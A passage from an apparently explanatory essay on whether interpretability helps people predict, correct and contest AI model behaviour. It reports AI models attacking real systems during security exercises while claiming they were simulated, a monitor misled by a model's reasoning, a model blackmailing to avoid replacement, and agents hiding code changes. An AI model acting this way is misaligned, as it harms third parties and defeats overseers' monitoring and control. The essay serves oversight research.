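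To check whether Claude recognises tests, researchers took 50 random points from each of its transcripts and counted a transcript if any of the passages for those points mentioned being tested. This happened in 4% of a sample of ordinary coding sessions. For 10 of 16 tests, it happened in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those tests Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate rose when researchers steered Claude towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

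Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside Claude differs between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it need not be a belief about being tested. Claude could instead be responding to artificial prompts or to the format of a benchmark, and the researchers' changes would affect that response too. If Claude is responding to stilted wording, it might treat a real but oddly worded housing application as it treats a test, which a developer who took the passage literally would not predict.

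Overseers also shouldn't assume that a model lacks a trait because the method's explanations don't mention it. Explanations from a verbaliser trained on a later layer of the Haiku model mentioned some of Haiku's odd habits but never the reward model. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that the method turns "Claude's thoughts into text" will treat a passage as testimony and the absence of one as proof of innocence. The method is safer as a source of hypotheses, which is largely how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it in their audits.

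### Tests that separate the two

The search for the faulty Russian data was a good test because the researchers might have found nothing. A developer who thinks she understands feature F in the benefits model can run similar tests that her explanation could fail.

She can first train a sparse autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights, as a baseline. If its features look just as meaningful and predict rejections just as well as those from the trained model, she has learned little about the model. She should then write down at least one rival hypothesis, such as that F responds to the district rather than to missing documents, and look for an application where the two hypotheses make different predictions.

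Before she runs that application, she should record what each hypothesis predicts. This guards against the hindsight that worried Trout, because she can't later persuade herself that she expected the result all along. Psychologists adopted the same practice after many of their published findings failed to replicate. She can also check the answer with a method that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two sparse autoencoders may make the same mistake, so changing the application would be a better check than training a second autoencoder.

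Barez and colleagues turn the five criteria in their survey into measurements, which would apply to feature F as follows:

| Criterion | What to measure | Applied to feature F |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Do the applications on which F seems most important change most when she suppresses it? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the finding covers | In what share of rejections does F make a real difference? |
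| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random starting points and rewording | Does a second sparse autoencoder also find F? |
| Causal validity | Whether the part is necessary, sufficient and specific | Does suppressing F stop these rejections and leave other decisions alone? |
| Human interpretability | Whether people do better with the explanation | Do officials predict new recommendations more accurately after reading about F? |

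According to the survey, researchers often report selected successes and leave out simple comparisons, and the field rewards explanations for being persuasive rather than faithful. Good results on the first four criteria would make it much less likely that F is spurious. Méloux and colleagues' statistical framework addresses only whether a finding is spurious, because they don't intend it for studies of what people understand.

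For the fifth criterion, Barez and colleagues measure how much an explanation improves the accuracy of people's predictions. If officials correctly predict 60% of new recommendations without the description of F and 75% with it, the improvement is 15 percentage points. The city could add a third group of officials who receive an equally fluent description of a feature from the random copy. If this group also reaches 75%, the officials who read the description of F have learned nothing specific about the model from it, even if the model now seems clearer to them.

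## Predicting a model's behaviour

The city is testing simulatability when it compares officials who have read a description of feature F with officials who haven't. Simulatability is how well a person given an explanation can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two such tests in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts the output for an altered input.

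Counterfactual simulation is a stricter test because an explanation of one case has to help a reader predict the model's answers in others. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

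### Measuring what an explanation adds

People can often predict a model's output without an explanation, because they know the right answer and assume the model will give it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made this harder by choosing equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. Before seeing any explanations, students still predicted the model's outputs correctly 63% of the time for film reviews and 71% for people's incomes.

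An explanation can also reveal the answer. LIME's explanations include the probability of the predicted output, so a student who saw one for a test case could read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore used different cases for the explanations and the questions in their forward test.

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers usually ask for each prediction twice. In the procedure that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out, the predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, and then sees the same material again with an explanation. The difference is the gain:

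gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

If the description of F raises the officials' accuracy from 60% to 75%, the gain is 0.15 and the normalised gain is 0.15/0.4, or 0.375, meaning the description has removed 37.5% of their mistakes. Officials who improved from 90% to 94% would have a gain of only 0.04 but a slightly higher normalised gain, 0.4. A negative value means the explanation made predictions worse.

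### Three early studies with people

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplies each property of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds the results. For some participants, the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while for others it used eight properties. Some could see the weights, and others saw only the model's prices.

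In the first experiment, everyone began by watching the model price ten apartments, so people who couldn't see the weights had to rely on those examples. The people who saw two weights were best at predicting the model's prices. The people who saw eight were worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result held in their second experiment.

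Seeing the weights didn't help people notice mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference nearly disappeared when people were given a note about the odd layout, which suggests the weights had drawn their attention away from the apartment. An official who could predict every recommendation might likewise stop asking whether they were right.

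Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions of model behaviour. They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised it by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests. No other result was clearly better than giving no explanation. With 20 such comparisons, about one would pass the usual statistical threshold by chance, so two successes are modest evidence. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but there was no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions.

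Chen and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict the models' other answers. Annotators who had passed an exam read explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and inferred, where they could, how the model would answer related yes-or-no questions. Their predictions were correct about 80% of the time. In one case where the explanation was misleading, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to whether it led to correct predictions.

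Nobody in this study made predictions without an explanation, so the 80% can't be credited to the explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so a person who knew the facts but had no explanation might have predicted their answers nearly as well.

### Models that explain themselves

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without a model's explanations. People predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions better when they had its explanations. AI judges also improved, by about 31 percentage points on average for the weaker judge and about 15 for the stronger one. The stronger judge gained less because it could already predict more of the answers without explanations.

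Mayne and colleagues used only AI predictors but ran a much larger study, testing 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, employees who might resign and moral dilemmas. The models' explanations of their own answers produced normalised gains of 11% to 37% in the predictors' accuracy. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

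These explanations are part of a model's output, and an overseer can get one just by asking. Evidence from a model's internals is harder to obtain, so it should help her predict the model's behaviour better than she could from its answers alone.

### Predictions from internal evidence

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected model behaviours, mostly from real conversations, and altered the prompts to find out what each behaviour depended on. For example, when a function in a short program had inputs named "max" and "min", Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly took "max" to be the highest possible result in 26 of 30 answers. It made this mistake in only one of 30 answers after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

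The researchers then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the probability that the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions in English about activations. Each score below is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

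| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The passages from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that changed and the behaviour. But a language model that checked the passages found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

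Without that link, a true passage could mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but xQc is also a famous streamer. Because the passages described famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

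Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much the same method had contributed to earlier discoveries about the causes of models' behaviours, such as the faulty data behind Claude's Russian replies. They described four of these behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

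The experiment put the tools at some disadvantage. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This excluded steering and most circuit research. Similar tools have also helped AI investigators find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such a habit often stands out because it shows up as content with no source in the prompt, whereas an ordinary behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt that the predictor can already see.

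AI predictors are also imperfect substitutes for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what to infer from written explanations about as often as people agreed with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) goes further and uses a second model of the same design, trained to predict the first model's outputs. Neither approach shows how well an official would do with a list of active features. She might gain more from it than Opus did, as Hong and Roth's weaker judge gained more than their stronger one, or she might be overwhelmed, like the people who saw eight weights.

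Few studies seem to have compared how well people predict a language model's outputs with and without evidence from its internals, and none of the experiments above did. The closest is the apartment study, whose model used at most eight properties of each apartment. There is therefore little evidence that interpretability findings would help a human overseer predict a language model's behaviour better than studying its past answers would.

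### From a known mechanism to a new input

Past answers cover only inputs that somebody has tried, so many researchers hope that knowing a mechanism will let people predict further. Their argument has three premises:

1. The mechanism works the same way in the new case as in the cases where researchers found it.
2. The new input engages the mechanism.
3. Nothing else in the model interferes.
4. So the model will do what the mechanism implies.

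People reason like this about simple machines. For example, someone who knows how a thermostat works can predict what it will do at a temperature it hasn't been exposed to before, provided that it isn't broken, the cold reaches its sensor and the boiler hasn't been switched off.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One checks whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, because its second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

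Li and colleagues examined the models' attention heads only on familiar strings. In some models, a head's attention distinguished the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the stricter rule on unfamiliar strings. The researchers could therefore use a model's internals to predict its behaviour on a kind of input it had not been given before.

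The argument's premises held up less well than its prediction. On unfamiliar strings, a quarter of the heads of the most common type did not follow the pattern they had shown on familiar ones, so the mechanism did not always work the same way. Other parts of a model could also interfere. Some of the simplest models classified familiar strings almost perfectly but judged unfamiliar ones by their first bracket alone. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit left over from early in training caused this, and that these models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

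Experiments on familiar strings were a poor guide to how a model's behaviour would change on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings often changed a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24.

It can also be hard to judge whether a new input will engage a mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues describe Gemma's response to a prompt for a script about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma interpreted this as charity and invented anonymous donations and scholarships. The charity story disappeared when the recipients were changed to "Fans", though someone who knew about the first response might have expected it to remain.

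Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used models' internal features to predict whether their answers would be correct. One of their methods does this by looking for the key variables of a known mechanism while the model processes a new input. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a causal role in the behaviour predicted correctness better than features without one. This is good evidence that mechanisms can be useful beyond the inputs on which researchers found them. But the method needs the model's activations on each new input, so an overseer couldn't use it to predict what the model would do before running it.

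### Long tasks and retrained models

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a search engine or a file system. Each tool's result becomes part of what the model reads next, so an overseer has to predict the tools' results as well as the model's behaviour. If she is right about each step 95% of the time and her errors are independent, she will be right about all of 20 steps only about 36% of the time. But she may not need to predict every step if she only wants to know whether the agent will delete a file, because many different sequences of steps could lead to the same outcome.

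The experiments provide little evidence about such tasks. Only about 9% of the prompts in Karvonen and colleagues' main collection involved tools or special instructions from a developer, and the answers they studied were at most 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They tested single responses. Even in a single response, the error about Twitch depended on a setting for a tool the task didn't need, and many more such details could matter in a long task.

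A prediction that assumes the mechanism works the same way may fail after retraining. In the bracket experiments, models with two or three layers could learn either rule, and which one they learned depended partly on the random numbers that training started from. Finding the stricter rule in one model therefore doesn't show that a new model trained on the same data will follow it.

Further training of an existing model may change it less. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions about its own behaviour while penalising changes to its ordinary outputs, and those outputs stayed almost the same. The mechanism behind them could still have changed. Developers also usually retrain a model to change its behaviour, and then they have to recheck any earlier explanation.

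### Forecasts without reasons

A program could have made many of these predictions. Huang and colleagues' methods produce a forecast from activations without anyone having to understand why the model will be right or wrong. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to forecast their own behaviour. After training on about 37,000 examples, the small model Qwen3-8B could predict whether a change to a prompt would alter its behaviour about as accurately as the much stronger Opus 4.8 could.

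A different model trained on the same examples predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so Qwen apparently didn't rely on special access to its own internals. But Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves had a small advantage over other models' explanations of them, so whether models have such access remains open.

Training models to give reasons was less successful than training them to forecast behaviour. On new cases, the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A model can therefore learn to forecast behaviour well without learning to explain it usefully to others.

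A forecast with a good record may be enough until conditions change. Suppose a program has learned to predict the model's recommendations from the city's application form, and the city is about to change the form. The official can't tell whether the program's forecasts will still hold. If a second program disagrees with the first, she has no way to choose between them until the new recommendations arrive. Someone who knew that the model rejects people from one district when a document is missing could at least check whether the new form still asks for the district and the document.

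A correct forecast can even suggest the wrong repair. In the bracket experiments, the most common type of head was a sign that a model would follow the stricter rule, but it worked against that rule. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention in models with these heads, the models followed the rule more closely. A developer who disabled the heads to stop a model from following the rule would have strengthened the behaviour.

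## Correcting a model's behaviour

The developer in the bracket example made a correct forecast but would have chosen the wrong repair. Conversely, people sometimes stop a fault without knowing what caused it. How much an overseer has to understand depends on whether she blocks a bad output before it takes effect, changes a component inside the model, or changes the training that produced the behaviour.

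### What each correction requires

An overseer can block a bad output without knowing why the model produced it, but has to understand the situation well enough to recognise that the output is bad. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode in which a classifier checks each action the model proposes and denies any that break its rules. During security exercises in 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems, and Anthropic later tested whether this classifier would have stopped them. It would have denied 66% of the model's actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in a third. Anthropic thinks the third may have looked too much like a legitimate exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

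A different monitor, which also read the model's written reasoning, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the first incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, so in this case the model's explanation made the overseer's task harder.

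Before changing a component, a developer needs to know what it contributes to the fault and what else depends on it. For example, detecting real fraud depends on feature F.

To correct a model's behaviour by changing its training, an overseer needs to know which examples or rewards taught the behaviour, or else find a remedy by trial and error. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude searched the research literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to correct ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. For all ten, Claude found changes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. A higher score is evidence that a remedy works on the benchmark, but researchers can obtain one without explaining the original fault.

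### Finding a fact and changing it

Many researchers expected that finding the source of a behaviour would show them where to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT models store facts with a method called causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. They run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. The model answers "Seattle".
2. They run it again with noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
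3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the recorded activations at one place in the model, and measure how much of the original probability of "Seattle" returns.

The activations that restored most of the probability were often in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues then changed weights in a middle layer to rewrite individual facts, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

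In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing helps to choose which layer of a model to edit. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layer where tracing has the largest effect. They found no such relationship, and could often replace a fact by editing a layer far from the one tracing identified. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. For one of these, the tracing results helped slightly to predict success, but knowing which layer they had edited was a far better guide.

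A transformer's layers add their outputs together, so a developer can change the model's answer without editing the layer that stores the relevant fact. Suppose a middle layer stores the fact and adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". If the developer edits another layer so that it adds 5 to the score for "Paris", the answer will change, although the middle layer still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle".

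Later research has been mixed. In 2025 Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch looked for the best possible edits at chosen places in a model. In one of their examples, edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit was almost no evidence that the behaviour came from the edited place.

Phillip Guo and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2024. They identified the components that look up a fact, which can differ from the components with the largest effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers reworded the question, had fewer side effects and were harder to undo by further training. Hase and colleagues had mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer, while Guo and colleagues also measured whether the change lasted. Knowing the mechanism may help more with making an edit last than with changing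 the answer initially.

Editing a fact in a model should also change its answers to related questions. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that edited models often failed to change their related answers correctly. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the editing methods they compared.

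### Control without understanding

Being able to change a behaviour does not show that one understands it, as the two hypotheses about the benefits model illustrate. Under both, the model recommends rejection when 2m + 3f is above 2, where m is 1 when a document is missing and f is 1 when the "fraud" feature is active. If the developer deletes the term 3f, the total can't exceed 2, so the rejections stop whichever hypothesis is true.

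Her correction works equally well whether the model had rejected everyone from the district or only those who left out a document, so she can't tell from its success which had happened. The city needs to know, because it may have to reopen the cases of people whose applications were complete.

People can also understand something without being able to change it, as astronomers understand eclipses. A successful intervention still provides some evidence because, on Woodward's account, it answers one what-if question, but it does not necessarily answer the others.

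Anthropic's pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of useful control with little understanding. The researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests using only a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes their understanding of what was happening in the model as "highly incomplete". It says the main difficulty is checking that the model behaved differently because it no longer recognised the test, and not because of a side effect of the intervention.

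### Steering compared with simply asking

If a feature represents a concept, strengthening it should make the model mention that concept. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford built a benchmark, AxBench, to compare this kind of steering with easier methods. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and tried to make the models include each concept while following an ordinary instruction.

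A language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero for any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a model that repeated the concept and ignored the instruction scored nothing. Averaged over the models and layers tested, the results were roughly as follows:

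| Method | What it does | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.89 |
| Finetuning, best version | Trains on answers that contain the concept | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a pattern learned from labelled examples | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strengthens the feature with the matching label | 0.17 |

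Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at detecting whether a text contained a concept. They scored about 0.70 where guessing would score 0.5, while the simple difference in means scored about 0.94.

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied later in 2025 that the features should be tested more fairly. A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it and can miss its effect on the output, as with the neuron that adds "John". When they chose features by the features' effect on the output, steering improved two- or threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly proposes that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

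This reply is convincing about steering, but it is also an admission that the labels did not provide the information needed to correct a model.

Christopher Potts, who helped build AxBench, defends interpretability more broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several improvements that came from interpretability, including better steering through causal abstraction. ReFT-r1, one of a family of methods that grew out of that research, scored about three times as high as the sparse autoencoders, though it still did worse than prompting. But a developer can't always use a prompt. For example, she may have no reliable way to word one that suppresses the model's recognition of tests.

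### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the features that had disappointed their team failed at a task directly relevant to safety. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. The baseline, an ordinary probe that could use every number in the activation, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar messages.

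A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar messages, but did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the sparse autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of that gap. Using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also gave poor results.

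A single task might be unrepresentative, so in 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on readable features with ordinary probes across 113 datasets. They included cases with few examples or wrong labels, where readable features might have helped. They found that readable features gave no consistent advantage over good ordinary probes.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point out that all these tests begin with a known concept, so anyone can collect examples of it and train a probe. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team largely agrees, and gives recovering a model's hidden goal as an example.

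### The search for a planted objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up a test of this kind of discovery in 2025. They used the Claude model that puts chocolate in recipes, which they had trained to exploit invented errors in reward models. It also exploited some invented errors that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective and not just a set of habits.

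Four teams of researchers who didn't know the model's objective had up to three days to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model, and it failed.

Interpretability contributed to the successes. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active when the model answered questions about its own behaviour. Some of these features were also active on texts about errors in reward models, which helped the researchers find the invented documents in the training data. But the documents described the errors openly, and teams could also find them with an ordinary text search. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise couldn't show how much each contributed. Four teams are also too few to support a general conclusion.

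The exercise did set a demanding standard for a diagnosis. Noticing that the model added chocolate would only have let a team predict more chocolate, but a team that found the objective could go through the list of supposed errors and predict how the model would exploit each one, including through habits the team had not yet seen.

AuditBench, a benchmark that Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, makes such comparisons on a larger scale. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator tested the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only put questions to the models, especially when another model wrote a wide variety of them.

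Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did not help the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It closely resembles the gap between visibility and understanding, though the investigator here is a machine. Models trained on invented documents were also easier to investigate than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. The 2025 exercise relied heavily on invented documents, so its result may be too optimistic for behaviours that arise in other ways.

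### A diagnosis that changed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain behaviour that nobody had planted in Claude. It occurred during exercises in which Claude was instructed to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. Claude was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. Throughout the incident, it mostly wrote that it was in a simulation.

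In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis and admitted it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now named two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (being willing to continue a task even though this could cause harm).

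Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence this way in only about 1% of its actions. This difference was the evidence for bias.

The researchers also returned to points in the record, changed what the model had seen and let it continue. When they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped the model from continuing by the same route. This is strong evidence against the first diagnosis, since a model that attacked only because it thought its targets were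 simulated should have attacked less often as it came to doubt that they were.

The same kind of experiment gave a different answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing the business was years old | 67% |
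| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A firmer prohibition in the instructions | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already identified the company as real, and its behaviour depended on whether it classed its actions as permitted. The two models did similar harm for different reasons, and training both to recognise real systems would have done little to correct either.

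These experiments changed the model's inputs and required no access to its activations. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations with two tools. The first measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Patterns for words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Claude referred to a simulation, the second tool, a natural language autoencoder, produced passages suggesting that the environment was real.

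In a further 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, the passages repeatedly described Claude as rationalising. Anthropic notes that this may be innocent, because Claude was writing an argument for continuing and the passages may simply have described that text. It calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and only "weakly" suggestive that Claude's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Its researchers trust Claude's written reasoning and answers to questions more than the internal evidence, mainly because they have more experience interpreting them.

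The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This evidence from another organisation supports the revised diagnosis, but it is also behavioural.

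### Causes in training

Biased reasoning describes how the model went wrong, but a developer retraining it also needs to know where the bias came from. Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder biased reasoning occurred in training, for instance when a model decided that breaking a rule was acceptable because no test would check it. Such reasoning did not become more common over time, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding it.

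Anthropic identified one decision that probably made the bias worse. It had made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without exercises that reward the model for accepting that a task is impossible. Later it took a copy from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of these exercises. The copy's average bias score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The released model scored about 4.1. Because this experiment changed the model's training, it is better evidence about how to repair the model than anything the researchers found in its activations. It doesn't show that the missing exercises caused the original bias, because the exercises could reduce a bias that had another cause.

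A fault can also have more than one kind of cause. In earlier tests, Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's interpretability team found that a pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it labelled "desperation", made blackmail more likely. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports a different cause, internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Both could be right, because changing either the model's activations or its training data could have made blackmail less likely. A developer could use the first finding to steer the model and the second to retrain it.

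### Whether the repairs held

Anthropic says its newer models no longer attempt blackmail in these tests, but a fix that works on the tests that prompted it can fail elsewhere. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In May, *Teaching Claude Why*, by Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas had a wider effect and reduced the model's own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas to about zero. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes other ways in which AI agents act against their instructions, such as altering records or hiding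 a change to computer code, so good results on the blackmail tests would not have shown that a model behaves well in other situations.

The evidence about the security incidents is also mixed. In a simulated exercise based on them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic replayed decision points from the original incidents, Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself, but almost never at the point where another model had begun attacking neighbouring systems. Repairing one general fault should have improved its behaviour at both points.

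The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in these exercises. The results therefore do not show what the models would do in a real system that they mistook for a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

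Internal evidence could help settle this disagreement. Researchers could suppress the newer models' recognition of tests, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and run the exercises again. If the rate of harmful actions stayed near 30%, the improvement would probably not depend on recognising the test. If it rose towards 82% and the researchers could rule out side effects of the steering, much of the apparent improvement would be doubtful.

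## Contesting a model's decisions, and who has to understand them

After a developer repairs the benefits model, the applicant it rejected still has a letter turning him down. He may want to contest the decision with reasons that the city has to answer. A second look would not be enough, because the city could rerun the model on the same form and send him the same letter without answering those reasons.

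Knowing what caused a model's decision isn't enough to contest it. Suppose an examiner gives an essay a low mark because the handwriting irritated him. A student who learns only that irritation caused the low mark has no grounds for an appeal. She also needs to know that her handwriting caused the irritation, and that the exam rules don't allow marks to depend on handwriting. Similarly, an applicant who learns only that "feature F caused the model to recommend rejection" doesn't know what in the application activated the feature, or whether the rules allow the decision to depend on that.

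He first needs to know which fact about him made the difference. If his two moves counted against him, he can show that his landlord sold the building. He also needs to know whether the city was allowed to count that fact, since a missing payslip may be a fair reason to reject an application, but living in a certain district probably isn't. And he needs to know what would have changed the result, so he can decide whether to send a document, correct a record or object to the rule itself.

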